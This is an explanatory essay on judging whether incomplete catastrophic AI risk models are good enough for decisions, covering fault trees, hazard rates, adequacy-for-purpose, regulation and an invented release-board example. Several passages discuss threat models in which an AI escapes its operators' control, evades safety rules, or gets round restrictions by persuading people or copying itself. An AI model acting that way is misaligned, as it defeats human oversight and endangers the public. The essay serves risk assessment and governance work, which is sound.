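# How to evaluate selective models of catastrophic AI risk

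## What a catastrophic AI risk model contains and leaves out

A catastrophic AI risk model is a simplified representation of how artificial intelligence could lead to very great harm. It can be a page of prose about one route to disaster or a network of many events, each with a probability. Governments and AI companies use these models to help decide questions such as whether to release a new system or which safeguards to fund first. Engineers also call a trained AI system a "model", so writers on the subject say "risk model" where the two could be confused.

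Risk modeling methods come mostly from older industries, especially nuclear power, and have only recently been applied to AI. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the Code never defines "state of the art" and that the field has not agreed on what it means.

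Definitions of catastrophe also differ across the field. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) assume for the sake of analysis that losing control to a superintelligence (an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects) is a catastrophe only if the superintelligence goes on to do major harm. A future in which people had permanently lost control but nobody had died would count as a catastrophe in the 2026 paper but not in Barrett and Baum's, so comparing probabilities from the two papers means comparing different outcomes.

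### Risk as three questions

Much of this work rests on a definition from nuclear-era risk analysis. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An answer to the first is a scenario, one sequence of events from a source of danger to a harm. Each scenario s gets a likelihood p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the whole list of these triplets:

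R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives a small example in which the scenario is a fire or explosion, its likelihood is 0.01 percent, and the consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and some embarrassment.

The 1981 paper also distinguishes risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the chance that the danger causes harm. The ocean is a hazard to everyone, but crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one on the liner Queen Elizabeth.

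Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion as equal to the certain loss of $10 million, and few people would treat the two alike. They wanted the full list of scenarios, or a curve showing how likely damage of each size or worse would be. Analysts often multiply anyway because a single number is easy to compare with a limit. But that number doesn't distinguish steady small losses from rare enormous ones, a distinction central to the study of catastrophes.

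A harder objection is that the list of scenarios is never complete. Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic who points out that the possible scenarios are infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the worrying scenarios are those nobody thought of. They conceded the point and added a category called "other", with its own probability. Risk modellers now often call this kind of probability a leak term. Kaplan and Garrick thought its size could be settled by the evidence that no scenario in the "other" category had happened yet. That evidence is much weaker for an AI system released last week, with abilities no earlier system had, than for a reactor design with decades of operation behind it. By 1997 Kaplan was asking for all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". That is sensible, but someone then has to judge which scenarios are important before the analysis has measured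 their importance.

### The forms a risk model takes

The simplest risk model is a written scenario, in prose or in boxes and arrows. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one for gradual loss of control, in which AI becomes good enough for wide use, displaces people from paid work, and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. No single AI system causes this outcome, which has no single defining event. Such a scenario can be useful without an estimate of how likely it is.

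*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks p(doom), slang for the probability of an AI-caused disaster, into three conditional probabilities. Each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The steps are that transformative AI arrives (p₁), AI takes over decision-making from humans (p₂), and its goals turn out to conflict with humanity's (p₃). The probability of disaster is p₁ × p₂ × p₃, so invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 would give 10 percent. The paper treats a world without an AI takeover as having no existential risk from AI. The total therefore leaves out the risk that terrorists use AI to design a pandemic virus that ends civilisation, however accurate the three probabilities are.

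Fault trees work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An AND gate means that every cause below it must be present, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Barrett and Baum's tree models a catastrophe that occurs only if six conditions all hold: superintelligence can arise from an AI that improves itself, someone builds such an AI, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not arrive at safe goals on its own, and nothing deters it.

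An event tree starts with a single event and branches at each yes-or-no question about what happens next. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts with the release of an AI model that can devise convincing phishing schemes, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. The tree branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect them, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

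Plain trees are poorly suited to causes that affect several steps. In a Bayesian network, each event has a probability for every combination of the events that influence it, so an attacker's skill can raise the odds at many steps at once. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to judge when AI-enabled hacking has become an intolerable risk, with phishing as its case study. The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so modeling an attacker and a defender who adapt to each other requires extending the network.

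A simulation over time handles change more directly. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, the monthly risk of catastrophe for a world that has escaped one so far. This has little to do with Kaplan and Garrick's "hazard". Twelve months at 1 percent each give a total, H, of 0.12, which the formula 1 − e^(−H) converts to a probability of roughly 11 percent for the year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over a full-speed "takeoff", the period in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. That chance corresponds to a total of about 1.39, or nearly 8 percent a month if spread evenly over 18 months, the length that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes from the same group for such a takeoff.

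Both papers divide the danger into two kinds. State hazard grows with each month that an AI system of a given ability is in use. Step hazard grows with each gain in ability, because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger system. If developers slow down, they spend more months at each level, which adds state hazard, but they also reach each level knowing more about safety. Whether slowing down helps depends on which effect is larger, and readers can't see that from a single overall probability.

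Formal toy models contain the least. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, toy models are extremely simplified and strongly distorted, and often represent only a few causes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reduces the race to build human-level AI to a choice between waiting and deploying. In the model, a shared catastrophe lowers every competitor's payoff by the same amount, so the loss cancels when a competitor compares the two options, and a bigger catastrophe deters nobody. This result about incentives depends on the cancellation, and the loss would not fully cancel for a competitor who believed that its own restraint made disaster less likely.

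### Capability tests and safety cases

Much of what AI companies publish about danger does not amount to a risk model. A capability test, such as the set of hacking exercises called Cybench, measures what an AI system can do. Touzet and colleagues treat the scores as inputs to a risk model because they measure a source of risk. A high score does not show who would use the ability, against whom, or how well the victim could defend itself.

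Company safety policies have the same gap. In a January 2026 survey of the industry's cyber thresholds by Jackson and colleagues, most of the thresholds that companies had specified described abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help. Meta started from outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, and worked back to the abilities required. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, bridge the gap by asking experts questions such as how likely a criminal group with access to an AI system would be to succeed at one particular step of an attack, if a given exercise were the hardest the system could solve. The experts' estimates convert a test score into a probability that a risk model can use.

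Forecasts of AI progress are also inputs to a risk model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Anyone using these dates in a risk model still has to explain how those capabilities would lead to harm.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Its authors break a main claim into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and look for conditions under which the argument would fail. Their work is organised by the logic of the argument, whereas a risk modeller traces events in order. For example, if tests showed that an AI system could not usefully help a novice with a weapon, a safety case could rest on that finding without tracing what every possible novice might do next.

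Touzet and colleagues, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn that a persuasive safety case can mask failure scenarios nobody examined. The same concern applies to the risk models built by SaferAI, the organisation where most of them work. Murray and colleagues, also at SaferAI, accept that not all scenarios "can or need to be modeled". Both groups see safety cases and risk models as complementary, and would use the results of a risk model as evidence in a safety case.

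### Structure, parameters and a small example

Every risk model has a structure, which consists of the events it contains and the connections between them. Most also have parameters, the numbers that go into the structure. Barrett and Baum published only the structure of their model, a tree, because they judged many of the parameters too uncertain to quantify without much more research. The tree still shows where an intervention could break the path to disaster. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues put structural choices before any estimate and warn that these choices are difficult to revisit later.

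Murray and colleagues calculate risk from three terms: how often someone starts a sequence of events, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm that results. In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each try twice a year to shut down a city's water supply, for a total of 40 attempts a year. To succeed, a group must get into the network (probability 0.2), stay undetected once inside (0.25), and then override the safety controls (0.1), so each attempt has a 0.005 probability of success. A shutdown costs $50 million.

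40 attempts a year × 0.005 × $50 million = $10 million a year

That is an average of one successful attack every five years. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a given year is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, about 18 percent. This is the baseline, the risk without AI assistance. If AI lets each group try four times a year and doubles its chance of getting into the network, there are 80 attempts, each with a 0.01 probability of success, and the expected loss rises to $40 million. The uplift, the amount that AI adds, is $30 million. Either change alone would have doubled the loss to $20 million, so an estimate that considered only the AI system's skill at break-ins would put the uplift at $10 million.

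So far only the parameters have changed. The model's structure is also incomplete, because it omits the utility's own employees, who are already inside the network. An insider skips the first step and succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025. Four such attempts a year add an expected 0.1 successful attacks to the baseline of 0.2. A risk model without insiders therefore misses a third of the successful attacks, and estimating its three probabilities more carefully would not reveal them.

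The harm term also obscures the range of possible outcomes. An average of $50 million could include a small chance that an attack poisons the city. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates capture uncertainty about the average and probably understate risk where extreme outcomes dominate. They recommend modelling those outcomes separately, which is a large part of assessing catastrophic risk.

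### Why every risk model leaves something out

Scientific models in general represent a selected part or aspect of the world. They also contain idealisations, which are deliberate simplifications or falsehoods such as frictionless ice. People who model AI have further reasons to be selective.

Reactor engineers know a reactor's components and can list most of the ways those components fail, although critics complained that even the list in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was incomplete. A general-purpose AI system has no comparable list of parts. The same system may write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks by itself, in settings its developers never saw. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in cyber offence alone, before breaking any of them into steps. Loss of control is even harder to map. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus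 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scenarios that involve one AI system or many and range from accidental to intentional, including people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. It calls assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

Unlike valves and pumps, people also react. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker whose first hundred phishing attempts fail will design the next one differently. Defenders learn too, so a risk model with a fixed attack and a fixed defence describes only one moment. Modellers can add these responses, but each one requires new parameters for which there is little data.

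The form chosen for a risk model also excludes some harms. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The written scenario of gradual loss of control starts from that disruption, so a regulator who accepted only risk models built with their method would never see the scenario.

No risk model will ever be complete, and companies will go on releasing systems while anyone waits for one. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound may be enough for choosing between two safeguards but useless for showing that a system's risk is below a limit. A risk model's adequacy for purpose, meaning whether it reliably does a stated job for stated users, can therefore change with the decision they are making.

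Someone has to decide what makes an incomplete risk model good enough to act on. Kaplan and Garrick regarded risk analysis as one input to a decision, alongside costs and benefits, and thought no risk acceptable in isolation. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance by policymakers. A developer with a product to release has reasons to judge an omission harmless, and the people who would suffer the harm may disagree.

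## Whether to judge a model by its completeness or by the decision it serves

A reviewer can count everything a risk model leaves out against it, or only the omissions that could lead its user to a wrong decision. The invented model of attacks on a city's water supply omitted the utility's own employees. A reviewer who judges by completeness objects to that whatever the model is for. A reviewer who judges by the decision objects if the utility wants to know its total losses, because insiders account for a third of the successful attacks, but not if the utility is only choosing between two ways of keeping outsiders off its network.

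### Adequacy for purpose

Philosophers of science call the second approach the adequacy-for-purpose view. Scientists had recommended it for decades, mostly without explaining what "adequate" meant. Parker (2020) gave two definitions in *Model Evaluation*.

On the first, a model is adequate if using it on one occasion achieves the purpose. Parker imagines a climate scientist who uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate on that occasion, even if she would often go wrong using the same procedure to study other changes in the climate.

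The second definition concerns a type of use and requires reliability. Whenever people of a certain kind use the model in a certain way under certain conditions, they must be very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to know whether the water at particular places on the coast will pass a dangerous height in the next 48 hours. The model is adequate for this type of use if, each time they used it, they would very probably get the right answer. Parker thinks the required probability depends on things such as how much is at stake.

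Only the second definition helps much with decisions about AI. Suppose a company releases a system after estimating a low risk, a year passes without a disaster, and the managers conclude that their risk model worked. Even if the true risk had been 20 percent a year, there would still have been an 80 percent chance of a year without disaster, so one such year is very weak evidence that the risk was low. A regulator who expects to rule on dozens of releases needs a model that gets nearly all of them right, and needs evidence of its reliability before any catastrophe happens.

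Parker also holds that a model's adequacy depends jointly on its target (the part of the world it represents), the user, the method of use, the circumstances and the goal. An accurate model can therefore fail because its equations are too complicated for users to find the explanation they need. It can also fail because one of its simplifications amplifies errors that are common in its input data, in which case the same model would succeed with better data.

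For example, an AI company might build a risk model while it runs a system only on its own computers, where staff can watch for misuse and cut off offenders. If the company later lets anyone download the system, the same risk model may no longer be adequate, even though it hasn't changed.

### The ideal of a perfect model

The rival view judges a model by how close it comes to representing its target perfectly and completely. This view has some appeal because reviewers could rank every model on one scale without asking who wants to use it, and a modeller couldn't escape criticism by saying the model was built for a different purpose.

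More detail can make a model worse at its job. *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (Winsberg and Harvard, 2024) uses the familiar comparison with a subway map. Passengers want to know which line to take and where to change. The map omits the distances between stations and the curves of the track, which would only make it harder to read. An error does matter, however, if it would disrupt a passenger's journey. Drawing two nearby stations as a single dot would be a serious mistake because passengers would think they could change trains there without leaving the system.

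The same book describes a more extreme case, a very simple climate model treating the Earth as a uniform sphere that absorbs sunlight and gives off heat. It yields a temperature of about −18°C, when the real figure is nearer 15°C. Nobody should use it to forecast anything, but it explains why a planet settles at a steady temperature. Similarly, the toy model in which a shared catastrophe fails to deter AI developers can explain an incentive but can't supply a probability.

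Parker argues that detailed, accurate models are not always the best tool, partly because users have limited time, though she accepts that they are desirable for many scientific purposes. In one of her examples, a study of flood protection and water supply in the Rhine delta, planners needed a model fast enough to compare many policies through the end of the century within a five-year programme. Companies that release new AI systems every few months have far less time. A risk model finished after a system's release cannot inform the decision to release it, however complete the model is.

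### When to stop adding detail

A modeller who gives up on completeness needs another rule for when to stop. The decision analyst Lawrence Phillips proposed one in *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984). He called a model requisite if its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The people who own the problem build the model with a specialist. They look at the results, notice what makes them uneasy, revise the model, and vary the inputs to see what changes. When this gives them no new intuitions about the problem, the model is requisite and they can stop.

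Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, describes how this worked at a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The product brought in 70 percent of revenue, and over 11 months the board had rejected any change to its design. Phillips interviewed the managers and drew a decision tree with two options, keeping the design or changing it. When the managing director saw the tree, he remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so Phillips added a branch for that. The final tree had 50 paths, not counting the branches for profit.

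At the next board meeting, several members disputed the probabilities and the financial figures, and the company tested their alternative numbers on a portable computer. The old design came out ahead only when three of the changes were combined, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new design that day.

Its members never agreed on the inputs, and they didn't need to. A much more detailed tree would probably have led to the same vote, which is a good argument for judging a model by the decision it serves. But Phillips's stopping rule depends on whether the people in the room are still having new intuitions. A company's release committee might run out of them because it has covered everything important or because its members all think alike, and the members would have trouble telling which.

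Phillips saw part of this danger. In the 1984 paper he held that a requisite model is more likely to be adequate if the people who build it hold varied views, argue with one another, and have a neutral specialist to help them. He later added a second sign of a requisite model, that the responsible decision maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do. That sign is worth little for the release of an AI system, since a manager under pressure to launch may stop feeling uneasy long before the model is adequate. The manufacturer's test carries over better, because a committee can count how many disputed assumptions would have to change together before its decision changed.

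### Who sets the purpose

One objection to the adequacy view is that it can excuse any omission. If a model only has to suit its purpose, a developer can narrow the stated purpose to exclude whatever the model leaves out. For example, a regulator might ask why a risk model omits theft of the AI system, and the developer could reply that it built the model only to study misuse by customers.

Parker's definitions partly answer this question, because a model's purpose can justify rejecting it as well as accepting its omissions. Parker gives the example of a climate model that represents the ocean as a slab with no internal movement. Anyone who wants to know how the ocean's movements will change can reject that model without running it. A regulator deciding on a full release can likewise reject a model that covers only misuse by customers, because the release would also expose the public to thieves.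 The developer can keep its narrow purpose, but it can't present the result as the risk of release.

The definitions don't stop a developer from choosing the purpose after seeing the results. To prevent that, someone other than the modeller has to write down the purpose beforehand.

Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, argue that nobody can decide what to represent, or how, without relying on values. They distinguish inductive risk, the risk that a factual claim a scientist endorses is false, from representational risk, the risk that a scientist's choice of what to put in a model is inadequate for the purpose. That purpose may be the scientist's own or that of other people who rely on the model.

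Their example is a clinical trial that compares the drug adalimumab with methotrexate. The choice of comparison is neither true nor false, but a patient choosing between adalimumab and a third drug, sulfasalazine, can't learn from the trial which is better. The builders of a risk model that counts deaths and dollars make the same kind of choice. A reader whose main fear is that humanity will permanently lose control of AI, with or without deaths, will find no estimate of that risk in the model.

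One way to keep values out might be for scientists to report probabilities and leave others to act on them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a version of this in 1956. Harvard and Winsberg reply that reporting a probability is also a way of representing the world, and that scientists can do it badly for the people they serve. This seems right for catastrophic AI risk, because deciding that a catastrophe starts at 50 deaths, or that the model should cover one year, influences the probability before anyone estimates it.

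Once people have settled what counts as a catastrophe and over what period, an estimate of its probability can be roughly right or badly wrong, so it isn't arbitrary. But the people who bear the risk should be able to see those choices and dispute them. Winsberg and Harvard raise public participation in modelling as one way to make this possible.

The last objection concerns claims of safety. One well-supported route to catastrophe is enough to show that a system is dangerous, but showing that its total risk is acceptable requires accounting for every route, including those nobody has described. A safety claim therefore needs coverage, meaning that the risk model includes a large enough share of the relevant scenarios. A defender of the adequacy view can agree, since coverage is necessary for this purpose. But this is a considerable concession, because the two reviewers then ask for much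 the same thing when the decision is whether to release a system.

### How older industries divide the work

Older industries face the same difficulty. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all of them combine two kinds of safety analysis. In a deterministic analysis, engineers take a short list of severe accidents and check whether the system would survive each one under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The result is a pass or a fail, and they don't need probabilities to reach it. In a probabilistic analysis, they trace as many accident sequences as they can and estimate, as realistically as possible, how likely and how harmful each one is.

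A reactor's designers, for example, have to show that emergency cooling would protect the core after a sudden breach of the main cooling system, even if the worst single safety-system failure happened at the same time. Aircraft makers have to show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however rare that is. The short lists have gaps too. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant involved a cascade of equipment failures and human errors that had been hard to predict with deterministic analysis. Probabilistic methods, which were better suited to such cascades, gained influence afterwards.

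Fields vary a great deal in how much they rely on probabilities. Banks rely mainly on them, backed up by stress tests against a severe recession or market crash that regulators specify. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, is at the other extreme. Certification requires evidence that someone can verify, such as measurements and test results, which rules out probabilistic risk assessments. Submarine safety engineers still use probabilities for new hazards that lack such evidence, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

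This practice supports the adequacy view. Several analyses together can be adequate for a purpose that none could serve alone, and Parker allows for this when she notes that the tool under evaluation may be a set of models. A pass-or-fail test guards against a few of the worst accidents without needing their probabilities, and analysts use the probabilistic analysis to look for accidents the test doesn't cover.

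Touzet and colleagues want a similar mixture for AI. They go further and argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, which would require a deterministic proof. They give three reasons why nobody can currently supply one. Developers can't draw up a stable list of worst accidents for a general-purpose system, because it may develop abilities they did not foresee. AI systems can find ways around safety rules, and nobody can directly test a catastrophic loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for urgent research into provably safe AI designs.

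Their demand for zero is stricter than any standard in the industries they describe. A reactor that passes its deterministic tests is safe against the listed accidents under the stated assumptions, and the Navy describes its goal as "maximum reasonable assurance". A more modest demand would be that an AI system pass a set of worst-case tests before anyone looks at its estimated risk. AI companies could meet that demand sooner, at least for some kinds of misuse. The release decision would still rest partly on a probabilistic model with gaps in it.

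### A lower bound and its uses

Experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance discussed how much the gaps matter, among other questions, at the workshop behind the 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues. The paper focuses on catastrophic misuse (hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and on some of the ways people could lose control of AI. Its conclusions are informed opinion based on the workshop discussion and the authors' later analysis, not experimental results.

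Participants were moving towards agreement that the field will need many risk models instead of one, partly because different questions call for different structures. A regulator asking whether an AI system has crossed a limit needs a risk model that is clear near that limit. A company choosing between safeguards needs one that accurately traces how each safeguard would interrupt the path to harm.

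Jackson and colleagues infer from this, on practical grounds, that a model may be adequate for one purpose but not for another, as Parker also holds. They suggest that enforcing a limit may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while ranking safeguards may require only the direction of an effect. Two models could give very different estimates of the expected damage in dollars and still rank three safeguards in the same order.

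Workshop participants thought many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because modellers choose a few scenarios from a vast range. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where specialists have long catalogued methods of attack. Participants also doubted that greater complexity is justified while data are so sparse, because a detailed model can look more accurate than it is.

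### Writing the purpose down

A purpose is useful for evaluation only if a model could fail to meet it. "To assess the catastrophic risks of our new system" is too vague, because almost any document about risk would qualify. A purpose statement should name the decision, the options, the threshold, the user of the model, the time horizon, and which errors would be worse. Existing rules specify only some of these items.

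Since August 2025, the European Union has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate systemic risks. The Code of Practice asks them to model and estimate these risks. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss how much testing a regulator may demand in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the European AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. Under EU law, a requirement must be suitable for its aim and necessary, meaning that nothing less burdensome would work as well, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefits.

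They apply these criteria to three sets of hacking exercises for AI systems. They think each set could be suitable for assessing one concrete scenario, in which a criminal uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, even though all three omit whole classes of attack, such as codebreaking. One of the three, HonestCyberEval, is cheap to run and directs the AI system to the parts of the code that contain the flaws. A system that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger because real attackers don't get that help.

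This is close to Parker's view, and it comes partly from people who work for the regulator. But they apply the criteria to individual tests. A developer could run a series of tests, each suitable for its own scenario, without anyone asking whether the scenarios together cover enough of the risk to support a release. Mougan and colleagues do want testing to continue until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk, but how much confidence is enough again depends on the decision.

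California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, has a different gap. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, developers of frontier models must define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must publish their risk assessments and their protocols for reducing the risk. The law defines the size of a catastrophe in deaths and dollars, but it covers risks that could "plausibly" contribute to one without specifying a probability. Developers therefore still have to decide how probable a catastrophe must be before they hold a system back.

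### A release decision

An invented case shows what a full statement looks like, and all its numbers are invented too. A company has trained a new AI system, and its safety board has to decide what to do with it. Before the modellers start work, the board writes this:

> The safety board will use the risk model to decide whether to release the system to the public, offer it only to vetted customers, or withhold it for a year. The model must reliably show whether the system, if released to the public, would have more than a 5 percent chance of contributing within 12 months to an event that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Releasing a system above that limit is a worse error than withholding one below it.

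A reviewer can check the model against every part of the statement. If the modellers consider only public release, the board learns nothing about releasing the system only to vetted customers, who might misuse it less often. The time horizon matters just as much, because a risk of 3 percent a year, if it stayed the same, would come to about 14 percent over five years. A company can't take back a system that people have downloaded, so a one-year model of that kind of release would miss most of the exposure.

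The 5 percent limit makes the arithmetic easy and is not a recommendation. Any such limit implies a judgment about how much worse a catastrophe would be than going without the system for a year. For a board that simply compares expected losses, a 5 percent limit implies that a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad. A board that thought it 1,000 times as bad should set the limit at 0.1 percent.

The modellers describe three routes to catastrophe. Criminals use the system to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid, with a probability of 1.5 percent a year. Someone uses it to help make a biological weapon, at 1 percent. Or the system escapes its operators' control and does the damage itself, at 0.5 percent. If the routes are independent, the probability of getting through the year without a catastrophe from any of them is

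0.985 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 0.97

and the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 3 percent. The assumption of independence makes little difference to this decision. However the routes are related, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the three probabilities, which is also 3 percent.

That is below the limit, but it does not by itself justify release. The board asked about the total risk, but the modellers have estimated only three parts of it. Another route, such as theft of the system by a hostile government, can raise the chance of at least one catastrophe but cannot lower it. If the missing routes together add a little more than 2 percent a year, the true total is over 5 percent. The modellers could add a leak term to allow for these routes, but they would then have to defend its size.

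Suppose the three estimates had been twice as high, at 3, 2 and 1 percent. The total would be about 5.9 percent. If those estimates are sound, any routes the modellers missed don't affect the decision, because the total is above the limit with or without them. The board can withhold the system based on a model it knows is incomplete. With the easy hacking test, by contrast, the reassuring result is the informative one.

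The board can still approve a system's release even though no risk model is complete, because it can also consider other evidence, such as worst-case tests, and how far the estimate falls below the limit. If the known routes total 3 percent, the missing routes need to carry only about 70 percent as much risk to push the true figure over 5 percent. If the known routes total 0.3 percent, the missing ones would need to carry almost 16 times as much. Someone still has to justify the assumption that the missing routes carry less risk than that, but this is much easier in the second case.

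Omitting defences, by contrast, makes the estimate of risk too high. Suppose the modellers who arrived at 5.9 percent had forgotten the company's own monitoring, which would halve the risk of both the infrastructure attack and the biological weapon. Including it changes the three probabilities to 1.5, 1 and 1 percent, and the total falls to about 3.5 percent. There is then no case for withholding the system, at least until someone finds another route to catastrophe.

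A risk model that leaves out both routes and defences is therefore not a true lower bound. The workshop's description fits only models whose main fault is missing scenarios and whose estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. The board should ask whether the modellers have counted existing defences before it withholds a system because of a high total, and ask about missing routes before it releases one because of a low total.

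The three-route model may still be useful for an easier job. Parker recommends switching to a less demanding purpose when nobody can tell whether a model is adequate for the original one. For instance, climate modellers who can't promise predictions within a stated margin of error may still be able to show what could happen. The board might use its model to choose between two safeguards. Identity checks on customers would halve the annual risk of an infrastructure attack, a cut of 0.75 percentage points on the original estimates. Tighter security around the computers that run the system would halve the annual risk of its escaping control, a cut of 0.25 points, so the identity checks look better.

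An omitted route that neither safeguard affects makes almost no difference to this comparison, so a lower bound is often good enough. But suppose the missing route is theft of the system, at 1.5 percent a year, and tighter security would halve that as well. Security now cuts the annual risk by a full percentage point, more than the other safeguard does. When the board is only choosing between safeguards, it can ignore much of what the model leaves out, but it has to look for any missing route that one safeguard would block and the other would not.

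## Deciding whether the omissions are acceptable

The safety board in the release example knows that its model leaves out some routes to catastrophe. It can't ask for all of them, so it needs a rule for deciding which omissions to accept. Modellers have at least four to choose from: include whatever the argument depends on, pick a few scenarios to represent the rest, search for hazards by a fixed procedure, or omit only what would not change the decision. Only the last rule can justify an omission outright. But nobody can apply it to a route they haven't found, and the other rules help modellers find routes and keep their number manageable.

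### What the argument turns on

To test an argument about a catastrophe, a model must include at least the factors the argument depends on. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) give an example in *Extinction Risks from AI*. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob replies that the rocket is pointing straight at the Moon, that the Moon will move, and that the rocket is too slow to get there before it does.

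To test Bob's argument, a model must include the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's motion and diameter, and the time the rocket needs to reach the Moon's original position. It can be inaccurate in most other ways. A diagram with a stationary Moon is useless for this purpose. A diagram with a moving Moon but no diameter is also useless, because a wide enough Moon might still be in the way when the rocket arrives, but this omission is harder to spot.

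Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true. The argument for it has four steps, and each one imposes a requirement on the model:

- People can't specify their values exactly. Human concerns therefore can't be ready-made labels in the model. If an AI can choose between actions named "help" and "harm", the modeller has already solved the problem of defining harm.
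- An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. The model must let it modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Humans depend on those surroundings to survive. Some outcomes in the model must stand for human extinction, and a crash in a boat-racing game doesn't qualify.
- Restrictions fail against a powerful enough AI. The model must contain at least one way round them, such as people the AI could persuade, the ability to copy itself, or physical barriers it could break.

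These requirements quickly rule out many existing test environments, because they have no outcome that could represent extinction. The remaining models are hard to study. A rigorous theoretical argument would require an outstanding team of experts to find the AI's near-optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it was near-optimal. Some versions of poker are simple enough for this, but the real world isn't. Every requirement on the list makes a model harder to analyse, so one that met them all might be too complex for any proof. Experiments are the alternative, but they might require building the kind of AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, if it exists, might be undetectable with current scientific methods.

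That conclusion assumes that a single model has to do everything. The researchers themselves hope that the question will split into independent parts, each simple enough to study. One model might examine whether a wrong goal gives an AI reason to gather resources, and another whether restrictions would hold. But an AI with more resources may also be better at getting round restrictions. If so, the parts aren't independent, and someone still has to model the connection between them.

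This rule is useful to the safety board but narrow. The requirements are necessary but not sufficient, as the missing diameter shows. They also cover only one argument. Even if Bob is wrong about the Moon's movement, the rocket may still run out of fuel. Similarly, a model that contains everything in the argument about extreme goals gives the board no information about the chance that someone will use its system to make a biological weapon.

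### Scenarios that stand for others

A modeller with hundreds of candidate routes can build a few in detail and use each one to represent others like it. Murray and colleagues do this for hacking, describing each attack by its attacker, target and method. The attackers come from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure, and the methods come from a study that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. Combining the three lists gives the 560 possibilities.

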